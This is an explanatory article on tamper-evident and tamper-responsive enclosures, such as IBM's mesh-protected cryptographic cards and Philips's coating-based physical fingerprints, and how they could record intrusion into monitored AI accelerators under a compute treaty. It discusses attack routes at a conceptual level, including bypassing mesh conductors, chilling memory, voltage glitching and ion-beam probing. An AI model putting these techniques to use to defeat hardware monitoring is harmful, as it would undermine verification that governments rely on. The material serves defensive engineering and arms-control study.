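# Tamper-responsive meshes, coatings and physical fingerprints for recording intrusion into AI chips

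## What a tamper record is for

Tamper-responsive barriers are physical enclosures for electronics that react when somebody breaks into them. Banks use them to protect hardware security modules (HSMs), the dedicated computers that hold the cryptographic keys behind customers' PINs. A typical barrier surrounds the circuit with a fine pattern of conductors, and the device erases its keys if someone cuts one. Some newer designs compute the key from random physical details of the barrier instead of storing it separately, so a hole in the barrier ruins the key. Researchers in AI governance are interested in both kinds because they would like to put something similar around AI accelerators, the processors (mostly data-centre GPUs) that train and run AI models.

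Inspectors need tamper records because they see the chips only occasionally. Suppose a country agrees to limit the computation used to train any one AI model, and every accelerator carries a small monitoring processor that counts operations and reports the total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design for such a processor, called a guarantee processor. Foreign inspectors come every few months, and between visits the accelerators stay in the owner's building. The owner can open one, reset the counter or disconnect the monitor, train whatever it wants, and put the parts back before the next visit.

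If the owner repairs the chip well enough after tampering with it, it looks the same to inspectors as it did on their last visit. They could then only catch the owner in the act, and the owner knows roughly when they are coming. A trace that nobody can remove takes away this advantage because it stays in the device until somebody looks, even if that is years later.

Suppose an owner alters 100 of 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 300 at random on each visit. If every altered device keeps a trace that an examination will find, one visit has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and two visits with fresh samples have a chance above 99 per cent. If the owner can restore 90 of the 100 well enough to pass examination, the chance on a single visit drops to about 26 per cent. If the owner can restore all 100, the inspectors will find nothing however many chips they examine.

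In a real inspection, an owner could tamper with only a few devices and report those as "lost", as Petrie and Aarne point out, so an agreement would presumably also need a rule about missing chips. But the barrier does not have to be perfect. They count a system as "secure enough" if, for most actors, the drawbacks of getting round it outweigh the benefits, and a serious risk of exposure is a large part of those drawbacks.

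### Resistance, evidence and response

The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) notes that engineers treat "tamper-proof", a term popular in marketing, as an aspiration and talk about narrower properties.

Tamper resistance is the difficulty of getting into something. A safe has it because thick steel slows a burglar down. But a burglar who learns the combination can open the safe, photograph what is inside and lock it again, and the safe will look the same as before.

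A wax seal on a letter has almost no resistance, since anybody can break it with a thumb, but it provides tamper evidence. Smith defines this as an irreversible physical change to the device that a later audit can observe. The hardware design firm Grand Idea Studio warns in its slides on anti-tamper mechanisms that tamper evidence succeeds only where somebody has a process for checking it.

A device with tamper response, such as a case that wipes its memory when somebody opens it, needs a sensor to detect the intrusion and acts at once, without an inspector present. It usually erases keys, though it can also shut itself down or start a log.

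Military cipher equipment went through versions of all of these, as Anderson (2020) recounts in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when sailors threw them overboard. The Russians printed one-time pads (sheets of random key, each used once) on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. These measures worked only if the operator had time to act. Surprise attacks often left none, so designers built cipher machines that erased their key settings when someone opened the case.

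Tamper evidence got more attention after the discovery that the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years. A thief who copies a key and returns the original can keep doing harm until someone notices. Engineers therefore looked for devices that would make keys hard to extract or make the extraction obvious. The owner of a monitored AI chip is in a similar position to the Walkers, because it has custody of the chip and every reason to return it looking untouched.

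Whether an agreement needs tamper evidence or tamper response depends on how the other side would cheat. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break a rule only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who are willing to break it openly. Evidence works against covert adversaries, and Petrie and Aarne argue that it is enough for verification, where inspectors can reach the chips and want to know what they have been doing. A broken seal is no use against a government that has just openly abandoned the treaty, because everybody already knows. A guarantee about future use therefore needs a tamper response, which can go as far as permanently disabling the accelerator.

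### The lid switch and its log

Suppose a server has a switch under its lid that adds a line to a log each time someone opens it, and inspectors read the log on their next visit. An owner with administrator rights can delete the line before they arrive. Even if the software has no delete command, the owner still has the hardware and may be able to restore an older copy of the log to memory.

A tamper record is resettable if somebody holding the device can return the record to the state that means "no intrusion", and irreversible if doing so would take something they do not have and cannot make. Even a tamper switch that works perfectly produces a resettable record if the device's owner can undo whatever the switch changed.

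In early bank HSMs, Anderson recounts, the power supply of the key memory ran through lid switches, so opening the lid destroyed the keys. The bank's own custodians kept the key material and reloaded it after maintenance. This suited the bank, which needed protection only from outsiders and individual members of staff. In a treaty inspection, the owner is the party under suspicion, and destroying a key that the owner can reload leaves no lasting record. The switch gives an irreversible record only if no copy of the key exists anywhere the owner can reach.

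The lid switch has another weakness, which careful handling of copies won't fix. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes the VISA security module, basically a safe containing a microcomputer, with lid switches that cut the power to its memory. A service engineer could disable the protective circuitry on one visit and extract the keys on the next. The disabled circuitry would never record the intrusion, so the engineer would have nothing to erase. Banks did not consider this a problem because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. Those safeguards would not protect against the owner of an AI data centre, who controls both the room and the service visits.

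Whether a change is irreversible also depends on the attacker. A laboratory may be able to quickly reverse a change that a technician with a toolbox cannot. Smith's basic example of tamper evidence is the security seal, which in theory must break before anybody gets in, but he adds that it is often easy to defeat.

### Keys, attestation and fingerprints

Most designs that aim for an irreversible record rely on a secret number called a cryptographic key. In a digital signature scheme, the device signs messages with a private key, and everybody else holds a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. Attestation uses such a signature to prove what a device is and what state it is in. The inspector sends a fresh random number, the device signs it together with a description of itself, and the inspector checks the result. Because the random number is new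 each time, an old response can't be reused.

Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of keys. NIST, the US standards institute, lists one definition in which the device alters or deletes the contents of its storage to prevent recovery, and a related one in which no information about the key's value survives. Its glossary entry for *zeroize* is looser and covers only removing the key from the equipment. The difference matters for a tamper record because an owner who has a copy of the key on file can put it back, and memory chips can hold a faint trace of their old contents after losing power.

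When a device combines attestation with zeroization, the record of tampering is a missing signature. If an intruder opens the case, the device erases its private key and can no longer answer the inspector's challenge, however neatly the owner rebuilds the case. Inspectors could check this remotely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send an "all OK" signal at frequent intervals, and that somebody investigate any that miss one. A missed signal is ambiguous, since a chip with a dead power supply also stops sending.

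A tamper record is reliable only if breaking into the enclosure destroys the private key before the intruder can copy it. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. An intruder who extracts the key intact can sign false statements that the enclosure is secure, indefinitely and from any computer, and the record will then mislead anyone who relies on it.

Many server processors already offer attestation without a strong enclosure. Their confidential computing feature isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which code is running. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that attacks published that year defeated this feature on server processors through physical access to the machine. This is why discussions of AI hardware include an outer barrier. When Petrie and Aarne looked at Nvidia's version for its GPUs in April 2025, Nvidia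 did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a physical object that offers a different way to hold the key. Manufacturing always leaves small random differences between copies of the same part, and a PUF's circuit measures these differences and turns them into a number. The most common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell tends to settle at 0 or at 1 when the power comes on, because of differences that the manufacturer did not choose and cannot easily reproduce. A first trusted measurement, called enrolment, sets the device's number. Later measurements differ slightly because of noise, so a correction procedure called a fuzzy extractor recovers the same key each time. When the power is off, the device holds no stored key for a thief to read.

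Petrie and Aarne describe how to apply the idea to a barrier. The device takes its measurements from a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, so the next measurement is wrong and the device can no longer derive the key that signs its attestations. With a lid switch, the device has to detect the intrusion and then erase the key, so an attacker can defeat it by disabling the sensor or cutting its power. With the mesh, the damage itself destroys the key, so erasure needs no battery.

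To undo the record, the owner would have to restore the mesh closely enough to reproduce the old measurement, or have obtained the key some other way. The key has to be in the chip's wires and registers while the device uses it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with the right probes could try to read it there. They suggest an enclosure that prevents anyone from reaching the wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

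### Who is trying to get in

Physical attacks range from tricks that need hardly any skill to projects that need trained specialists and a lot of money, as Weingart (2000) wrote in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey by one of IBM's hardware designers. The usual ranking of the people behind them also comes from IBM, where Abraham and colleagues proposed three classes:

- Class I, clever outsiders. They are often very intelligent but may not know the system well, and they have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
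- Class II, knowledgeable insiders. They have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments.
- Class III, funded organisations. They can assemble teams with complementary skills, analyse a system in depth, design attacks specially for it, and recruit Class II people to help.

A state belongs in Class III. Product designers have used the ranking to state which attackers a product should stop. By Anderson's account, an ordinary microcontroller should stop clever outsiders, while IBM's 4758, a cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, was meant to stop funded organisations. He also calls the ranking "a bit dated". A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip at a scale of tens of nanometres, cost several million dollars when Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996, though even then attackers on a low budget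 could rent time on one. By 2020 Anderson put the rent at about a hundred dollars an hour, and Class I attackers now use Class III equipment.

The ranking leaves out whether the opponent can get unsupervised access to the device, which Anderson and Kuhn think is the critical question. A bank can usually prevent such access, so fairly simple measures may be enough. The state in the inspection scenario has months alone with thousands of accelerators, so it can ruin a few dozen while it learns how to attack them. It may also have helped design or manufacture the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne worry in particular that it could have left in a subtle weakness, for instance to a specific type of laser attack. They imagine covert efforts with hundreds of specialists and overt ones with thousands.

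They judge that state attackers can probably compromise today's best enclosures, but they do not know the cost per device, which is the figure that matters for arms control. A spy who wants one set of model weights may need to get into only one machine, while a state that wants to train a forbidden model has to open thousands of accelerators, disable the monitor in each, and get them all past inspectors.

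## Meshes that erase keys

IBM has sold security cards with key-erasing enclosures since 1997. The first was the IBM 4758, a card that plugged into a server and did cryptographic work inside a sealed module. According to IBM (2007), in November 1998 it became the first product to pass at Level 4 of FIPS 140, the top level of the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Its successors keep the design, and IBM's published security policies for them describe fairly precisely what happens when someone breaks in.

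### The layers of the package

The policies give much less detail about how IBM builds the enclosure. From the inside out, the 4758 has a circuit board, a metal shield, a sensing mesh, potting resin and an outer case. The patent *Tamper-proof enclosure for a circuit card* describes a communications card for banks with the same layers in the same order. It does not name the product, so small details may differ from the 4758, but it explains what each layer does.

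The circuit board in the middle holds the chips, the stored keys and the circuit that monitors the mesh. The monitoring circuit has to be inside the mesh because an attacker could disconnect one outside it.

Rivets hold the board in place inside two metal shells. The shells give the mesh a firm surface to wrap around. They also block much of the radio noise that the electronics give off, which can carry information about the keys.

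The mesh is a sheet of insulating material with closely spaced conductive lines on it, and it covers the top, bottom and all four sides. The materials company W. L. Gore & Associates sells this kind of mesh. *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, by Isaacs, Morris and colleagues, describes a package that IBM and Gore developed together for a cryptographic coprocessor.

The hole where a cable leaves the enclosure is an obvious way in for an attacker. In the patent's design, the edges of the mesh overlap at the hole and the cable runs out between the two layers, so there is no straight path from the outside to the board.

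Workers then spread resin over the wrapped mesh, let it set, and embed the package in more resin inside a copper case. Once the resin hardens, nobody can unwrap the mesh, and anyone digging towards the board has to scrape the resin off fine conductors without breaking one. The copper case holds the block together and attaches it to a larger board with the connectors.

When the engineers cycled the package up to 85 °C in testing, trapped air expanded and sometimes broke the mesh at the cable hole. The polyurethane resin also softened, which let the air lift the edge of the mesh and could make the case bulge. The inventor switched to polyamide, which stays stiffer when hot, and plugged the hole with a small resin-filled cup. The fix mattered for security as well as reliability, because a mesh that breaks in the heat erases the keys just as a drilled one does.

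### From a cut conductor to an erased key

The policy IBM (2012) published for the 4765, which came two generations after the 4758, describes an intrusion almost step by step.

If somebody drills into the module, the drill bit cuts a conductor or presses two together and shorts them. A cut stops current flowing along the line, and a short gives it a new path, so either one changes what the monitoring circuit measures. Petrie and Aarne mention two suitable measurements: the resistance of a mesh, or the capacitance (ability to store charge) of a long conductor folded back and forth around the enclosure. IBM's policy does not specify which one the 4765 uses.

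The monitoring circuit classifies the penetration as a "hard tamper" and starts the erasure. This happens entirely in hardware, so an attacker who has taken over the card's software can't use it to stop the erasure.

The card can erase its keys quickly because of how it stores them. It keeps its most valuable secret, a 4,096-bit private key that signs its attestations, only in encrypted form. The 256-bit decryption key sits in a small battery-backed memory chip that can clear itself at high speed. Once the chip has cleared that key, the private key is unreadable, even if an attacker recovers the entire encrypted copy.

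IBM gives the time for this as microseconds in the policy's main text and milliseconds in its glossary. Both are much faster than a drill, but the policy includes no test results for quicker attacks.

The rest of the memory takes longer to erase. The card short-circuits ("crowbars") the power supply of its ordinary battery-backed memory to drain it. Its working memory loses its contents within milliseconds once the power stops, and a separate circuit wipes the data buffers. The module then stays in reset until somebody removes the batteries. New batteries don't make it work again, because it cannot finish starting up without the erased secrets.

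The card keeps its keys after milder events. If the temperature or voltage strays moderately out of range, the card resets itself until conditions return to normal. If somebody pulls the card out of its slot, it sets a warning flag, but the customer's software can respond by erasing the keys.

Software can clear that flag afterwards, so the 4765's record of removal from the server is resettable, much like the lid-switch log. Its record of mesh penetration is far more durable.

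### Attacks that leave the mesh alone

Erasing a key does little good if the memory still holds traces of it. These cards store keys in static RAM, which loses its contents gradually when the power stops, and more slowly when it is cold. An attacker could chill the module, break in, and try to read the keys before they fade.

The 4765 therefore treats extreme temperatures and very rapid temperature changes as intrusions. IBM combines separate sensors with others built into the chips, so that an attacker can't evade them by cooling only one part of the module. The self-clearing chip also helps because it actively erases the most important key instead of waiting for it to fade.

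If a memory cell stores the same bit for years, its transistors change slightly, and a laboratory might be able to work out the old bit from the damage. Keys are especially exposed because they tend to stay in one place for the life of the card. Both the 4764 and the 4765 periodically invert the stored bits so that each cell spends time at both values. In the 4765, the memory chip does this itself, and faulty or malicious software elsewhere on the card cannot interfere.

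Voltage sensors guard against an attack that leaves the mesh untouched. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can disturb a chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature on its startup software. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly pass and let the attacker's own software run. IBM's cards monitor for abnormal voltages, and the 4765 also conditions its clock signal inside the enclosure so that the server outside does not control it directly.

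IBM lists radiation among the threats that the 4764 detects. Strong ionising radiation can damage memory cells so that they keep their old values, which would defeat erasure. The 4765's policy mentions only temperature and voltage, but this may just be a shorter list, since IBM does not say that it removed the radiation sensor.

For AI accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors that detect lasers. They would also spread the sensors around the enclosure and let each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not prevent the response by disabling a single part.

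### Why the card cannot sign afterwards

IBM calls attestation "outbound authentication". It begins at the last stage of manufacture, when the card, inside a secure vault, generates its own key pair. IBM's certificate authority then signs the public key to certify that it belongs to an untampered card running a particular version of the software. The private key never leaves the card. The card also sets a hardware bit that permanently prevents anyone from initialising it again.

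When IBM updates the card's lowest software layers, the card generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with the old private key, and destroys the old private key. These signatures form a chain of certificates from the current key back to the factory. When an inspector sends a challenge, the card returns a signed health report.

An intrusion destroys the private key at the end of this chain. Even if an owner got the electronics running again and created a new key, they couldn't link it to the old one, because that would require the old key's signature. The owner also can't reload a copy as the early banks did, because the key never left the card and IBM keeps no database of device secrets. So the erasure meets the condition for an irreversible record if it happens before the intruder can read the key.

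IBM's guarantee allows for that exception. A valid signature shows either that the untampered card produced it or that the card disclosed its key.

A cheating owner could also replace the dead card with a new one, which would have a genuine IBM certificate but a different key. Inspectors would notice the swap only if they had recorded each card's public key on the first visit.

The arrangement also gives IBM a lot of power. Whoever controls the factory's certificate authority could certify a rigged module as untampered, and IBM can authorise a command that makes a specific card destroy its secrets. Banks are presumably comfortable with this, but two rival governments would have to agree on who runs the factory.

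A missing signature is ambiguous here too, because severe overheating or overvoltage erases the keys just as drilling does. Pulling a jumper wire on the outside of the module also erases them. IBM provides the wire so that customers can destroy the secrets before sending a card away for service. An owner could pull it and blame a cooling failure.

On the 4765, the server can read the type of tamper event from registers on the card. After the secrets are erased, the card switches to diagnostic software that lets engineers analyse the failure. IBM says that engineers had to take earlier modules apart, which destroyed the traces of their tamper history. But IBM built this for failure analysis with the customer's permission, so an inspector would need to know how well it resists a customer who has tampered with the card.

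### From the 4758 to the 4770

A mesh detects an intruder on every side, while earlier bank modules, which were steel boxes with lid switches, detected one only at the lid. IBM sold Level 4 models of the 4758 with a mesh, and a Level 3 version of the second generation that relied mainly on a contact under the cover.

The first 4758 could erase its keys but had no built-in way to prove its identity to outsiders. IBM added this ability, called outbound authentication, with the second generation in 2000. It was more important for inspection than key erasure, because it allows a distant party to notice when a signature is missing and suspect that the keys may have been erased.

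The 4764 followed in 2003 with a faster processor and much the same functions. IBM changed the potting material in later versions as it moved to lead-free and mercury-free production. In the 4765, IBM replaced the separate tamper-detection components with integrated ones and added the fast-erasing memory chip. It also ran the security software and the customer's programs on separate processors, so that the customer's programs could not modify the card's code.

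IBM also removed from the 4765 a dormant feature of earlier cards that would have let the factory return a tampered card to service with new secrets. IBM says that company policy kept it from ever using the feature, but the earlier cards still had to retain some secrets to support it. Without the feature, the 4765 destroys every secret it holds when it detects tampering, and the card can't be returned to service.

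The 4767, 4769 and 4770 came next. The 4767 reached Level 4, although NIST's *Certificate #3164* is now marked "historical". IBM (2023) still claims Level 4 in every applicable area in its policy for the 4770, the current card. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) describes the 4770 only as a card whose firmware runs within a "secured tamper responding hardware boundary", which gives little idea of how the enclosure has changed since the 1990s.

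### What Level 4 covers

*FIPS 140-3 Explained*, by the security company SecureW2, summarises the four levels of FIPS 140, from basic software at Level 1 to hardened modules with protection against environmental attacks at Level 4. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme.

The physical part of Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any side and immediately erases the keys. It also covers abnormal temperatures and voltages, which an attacker might use to get around the enclosure. Much of the assessment concerns other areas, such as the user roles, self-tests, key management and electromagnetic compatibility listed in IBM's table for the 4765.

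A certificate applies only to particular versions of the hardware and firmware. For the 4764 and 4765, it covers the module and its lowest layers of software. The operating system and applications need their own validation. NIST also lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable for the 4769 and 4770, so their Level 4 rating does not cover that category.

Level 4 certification is good evidence that a mesh responds to the attacks in the standard, but it doesn't show how much a successful attack would cost per device.

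### Who holds Level 4 in late 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines. They were probably referring to four certificates that fit that description. One is for IBM's 4770. Two are for the 4769: NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023) and an earlier one listed in sec-certs, a public database of security certificates, as *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. The fourth is NIST's *Certificate #3932*, for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. If so, the four devices they counted are only three product models.

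NIST granted all four certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, and was due to move them to its historical list on 21 September 2026. After that date, US government buyers can use only FIPS 140-3 certificates for new purchases, according to SecureW2 and the HSM maker Utimaco. Utimaco's statement appears in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, its announcement about a product certified one level lower.

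The retirement did not make any card easier to break into; a 4770 has the same enclosure as before. But the list of valid Level 4 products may now be very short or empty, and it is unconfirmed whether IBM or Private Machines has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at that level.

The available records are inconclusive. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists a newer Private Machines product, the ENFORCER R2, as awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025. NIST's *IUT list*, which covers modules still in laboratory testing, showed 225 modules on 28 November 2026 and withheld one. None of those shown was an IBM card of this family or a Private Machines product. A module leaves the list when the laboratory submits its report, so its absence could mean that testing has finished or never started.

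atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, the certificate list of the laboratory that tested the 4770, runs to August 2026. From mid-2022 onwards, its only Level 4 entries are the 4769 and the 4770.

Level 4 was a small market even before the change. IANA, which manages the internet's root domain records, said in its *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) that it had chosen the Keyper module partly because no other viable device met Level 4. The manufacturer then stopped making the Keyper and left the business without a successor product. The Keyper also could not transfer a private key to another vendor's device. Verisign, which holds a second key for the same root records, announced a move from the KeyperPLUS to a Thales module (Wessels, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, 2025).

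An AI agreement might need enclosures for hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but these suppliers have sold a niche product to banks and infrastructure operators. Someone would probably have to build most of the manufacturing capacity.

Private Machines may be the more relevant of the two companies because it encloses more than a card. In *Private Machines*, the software firm HashiCorp, a business partner, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first Level 4 "cloud-ready server". This is marketing copy, but NIST confirms that a physical tamper event on the ENFORCER R1's enclosure immediately erases the module's secrets. So a Level 4 enclosure can be larger than a plug-in card, although an ordinary server is much easier to cool than a rack of AI accelerators.

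### "The 4758 was broken"

Petrie and Aarne say that nobody had publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices on sale when they wrote, but they acknowledge in a footnote that somebody broke an older IBM coprocessor. Critics are likely to cite that attack as evidence that meshes like IBM's have already failed. The objection holds only if the attack went through the older card's enclosure rather than its software, and they don't specify which it was.

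A security card answers commands from the server. If the designers chose those commands badly, an attacker might combine several permitted ones to obtain a key that the card should have kept secret. The mesh would not detect this because it would still be intact. The manufacturer could fix the flaw with new software, and the flaw would not help anyone drill into a module. A way through the enclosure would be much more serious, because it could work on every card of the same design, including those already in use.

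The phrase "was broken" therefore does not show that the mesh failed. An attack on application software would not contradict the Level 4 certificate, which does not cover that software.

It would still matter for AI chips, because a monitored accelerator also needs software that answers commands, and a flaw there could let the owner cheat without leaving a physical trace. The 4765 limits the damage by keeping applications away from the private key that proves the card's identity. Even if an application leaked every secret it could access, that key should not be among them. A guarantee processor could separate its attestation key from the rest of its software in the same way.

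### Batteries, constant watching and secrecy

The mesh needs power all the time, including while a card is in a warehouse or on a lorry. In the 4765, the batteries are outside the sealed module, where a technician can replace them with a kit. A warning appears when the voltage drops from a nominal 3.0 volts to 2.8. An attacker can reach the batteries there too, but the key memory also depends on them, so disconnecting them while the server is off erases the keys.

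This is a safe way to fail when protecting a secret, but it is less convenient for identifying cheats, because a card also becomes unable to sign if its owner forgets to replace the battery. An owner with thousands of cards would have to replace every battery before it ran out, or explain the dead ones to the inspectors.

Even with good batteries, the monitoring circuit has to detect the intrusion in time. If an attacker could connect a bypass around a conductor before cutting it, the circuit would keep measuring a normal value and never start the erasure. The resin and fine lines make this hard, but the key exists independently of the mesh and survives unless the circuit reacts. Designs that derive the key from the barrier itself are meant to remove the need for both this reaction and the battery.

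The remaining weakness is secrecy. Petrie and Aarne note that neither IBM nor Private Machines has released much about its tamper protection. They attribute this to a common practice in hardware security, where designers keep details secret in the hope of slowing attackers, who have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. A bank can accept this secrecy because it trusts the manufacturer, so the lack of information hinders only thieves.

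Rival states, each wary of a weakness planted by the other, would want their own engineers to examine the design. Secrecy also makes the lack of published breaks less reassuring. Few outside researchers know enough about these enclosures to attack them efficiently, and an intelligence agency that found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret. Isaacs and colleagues, who conclude that the package reliably prevents unwanted access, work for IBM and Gore, the companies that developed it.

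## Coatings whose random structure is the key

In the early 2000s, smart card makers were developing protective layers for single chips that were hard to strip off without ruining the circuits underneath. Some chips also had a sensor that stopped them working if the layer was missing. But the sensor only gave a yes-or-no signal, so an attacker with a focused ion beam could rewire the chip to always indicate that the layer was present, and then take it off.

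*Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues at Philips, 2006) proposed a coating with no such signal to fake. The coating contains randomly scattered particles, and sensors on the chip measure their electrical effect. The chip computes its secret key from these measurements whenever it needs the key, then deletes it. Making a hole in the coating changes the measurements, so the chip computes the wrong key. Researchers call this design a coating PUF.

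The coating needs no battery, so even if an attacker spends months making a hole in an unpowered chip, the chip should compute the wrong key the next time it starts.

### Measuring the coating from underneath

The Philips coating is made of aluminophosphate, a hard, chemically resistant material, with particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide mixed in. The titanium nitride absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, so an attacker can't see the circuits through the coating. The manufacturer can simply spray the mixture onto the chip.

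An array of comb-shaped sensors sits under the coating, in the chip's top metal layer. Each sensor measures capacitance, which depends on the particles above it. The particles vary at random in size, shape and position, so every sensor on every chip gives a different reading. Someone who measures the coating from above also gets different readings, because the capacitance is very sensitive to where the particles sit relative to the sensor.

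To take a reading, the chip connects one sensor to an oscillator, whose speed depends on the sensor's capacitance. It then counts the clock cycles that pass during 1,024 oscillations. Temperature and supply voltage also affect this count, so the chip takes two more: C₀, with no sensor connected, and C_ref, from a reference sensor under the same coating. It then calculates

(Cᵢ − C₀) / (C_ref − C₀)

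for each sensor i. If warming raises every capacitance by the same proportion, the top and bottom of the fraction rise together and the result stays the same.

### Enrolment and reconstruction

Even with this correction, two readings of the same sensor are never quite identical, and a single wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. The fuzzy extractor solves this problem with helper data, which the chip records at enrolment and uses to correct later readings.

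Enrolment takes place once, at a controlled temperature, in the hands of an enroller whom everybody trusts:

1. The chip measures all its sensors.
2. It sorts each reading into one of several intervals, a step known as quantization. The manufacturer sets the boundaries so that a reading is equally likely to fall into any interval. Each interval stands for a short pattern of bits, and together the patterns form the chip's fingerprint.
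3. For each sensor, the chip records an offset, the distance from the reading to the middle of its interval.
4. The chip picks a random key and adds redundant bits to it with an error-correcting code. It records the positions at which this longer string differs from the fingerprint.
5. The chip calculates the public key that belongs to its secret key. The enroller signs the public key and the helper data (the offsets and the list of differences), and the chip stores the signatures and helper data in ordinary memory.

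The chip does not store the key or the fingerprint. When it needs the key later, it reconstructs it:

1. The chip checks the enroller's signature on the helper data.
2. It measures its sensors again.
3. It adds the stored offsets, finds the intervals, and turns them back into bits. It then flips the bits at the recorded positions, which gives the longer string from enrolment with perhaps a few errors. The error-correcting code removes the errors and leaves the key.
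4. The chip calculates the public key again and checks it against the enroller's signature.

If either check fails, the chip shuts down permanently.

An owner who damages the coating can't enroll the chip again, because new helper data would need the enroller's signature. Tuyls and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the enroller's public key, which is wired into the chip, but they don't build the hardware to ensure this. Inspectors wouldn't have to rely on that hardware if they recorded each chip's public key on their first visit, as with IBM's cards.

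### An example with four sensors

Suppose a chip has four sensors and eight intervals, numbered 0 to 7. To make the intervals equally wide as well as equally likely, the chip converts each reading to a stretched scale that runs from 0 to 8. A reading of 2.9 on this scale falls in interval 2, whose middle is 2.5, so its offset is −0.4.

| Sensor | First reading | Interval | Bits | Offset | Later reading | Later reading plus offset | Interval |
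|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2 | 011 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6 | 101 | +0.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 000 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 110 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4 |

Sensor 1's reading has drifted from 2.9 to 3.1. Without the offset, the chip would put it in interval 3, but the offset brings it back to interval 2. Offsets correct any drift of less than half an interval.

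Sensor 2 has drifted further, from interval 6 to interval 7. The chip uses a Gray code, in which the patterns for neighbouring intervals differ in only one bit, so it now reads 100 instead of 101, and one of the twelve bits is wrong. A standard error-correcting code can store an eight-bit key in twelve bits and correct any single error, so the chip still recovers the right key.

Suppose somebody drills into the coating above sensor 4, and the sensor's reading falls from 4.8 to 1.9. The offset changes this to 1.6, which is in interval 1. The pattern for interval 1 is 001, while the correct one is 110, so all three bits are wrong, and the code can repair only one. The chip computes a wrong key or none at all, fails the final check and shuts down.

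An attacker can read the helper data, so it must not give away the fingerprint. An offset should reveal only where a reading lay within its interval, not which interval it was in. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, warn that the usual way of calculating offsets for equally likely intervals leaks information. On the raw capacitance scale, the outer intervals are wider than the middle ones, so a large offset suggests an extreme reading. Tuyls and colleagues calculate offsets on the stretched scale, where every interval has the same width. They say this leaks nothing unless the attacker knows the spread of capacitances better than the manufacturer does.

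### What Philips measured

The team made a batch of chips with 31 sensors each and measured 36 of the chips. One sensor on each chip served as the reference, which left 30 for the fingerprint. Readings from a single sensor varied with a standard deviation of about 1 unit, while readings from different chips varied by about 19. Dividing the readings into eight intervals gave three bits per sensor and a 90-bit fingerprint. Eight was close to the most intervals the noise allowed, because with nine or more the chance of a reading landing in the wrong interval would have exceeded 10 per cent.

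Fingerprints from two different chips differed in about half their bits, as two unrelated random strings would. Repeated fingerprints from the same chip had fewer than four wrong bits, so the team planned for an error-correcting code that can correct four wrong bits.

Error correction uses up part of the fingerprint. If a fraction p of the bits may be wrong, even an ideal code loses a share h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). With four errors in 90 bits, h is about 0.26, which leaves a key of 66 bits. One practical code would turn 63 of the 90 bits into a 45-bit key, and a second code could extract some more key bits from the other 27. Modern systems typically use keys of at least 128 bits. At the same error rate, an ideal code would need a fingerprint of 174 bits to produce a 128-bit key, or 58 sensors at three bits each.

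### The ion beam test

Attackers usually reach the wires that carry the key by making a hole with a focused ion beam and filling it with metal to form a surface contact for a probe.

Tuyls and colleagues tried the first part of this on one of their chips, using a beam of gallium ions to make two holes in a coating 6 micrometres thick. Each hole was 100 micrometres square and about 1.5 micrometres deep. Although neither hole went through the coating, 14 of the 90 fingerprint bits changed. The planned error-correcting code can fix only four, so the chip would have lost its key.

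They also report that the reading of the sensor directly under the beam fell by 40 for the large gallium hole, by 34 for a hole 15 micrometres across and 4 micrometres deep, and by 28 for a beam of argon ions. In roughly the same units, normal noise is about 1.

Several sensors changed in the first test because ions lodge in the coating and alter it for some distance beyond the hole. The chip's security depends heavily on this spread. Each sensor supplies three bits, so a hole that disturbed only one sensor would cause at most three errors, which the code would correct. The chip would then keep working with the right key despite the hole. The damage in Philips's tests caused between 8 and 14 bit errors, well above what the code can correct, but a cleaner way of cutting might cause few enough to be corrected. Philips was testing its own invention, and published the full set of sensor changes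 for only one damaged chip.

### How much of the key the attacker learns

After making a hole, an attacker could switch the chip on and probe it while it tries to reconstruct the key. The resulting key would be wrong, but most of the fingerprint would still be right, so the attacker would have a good starting point for guessing the rest.

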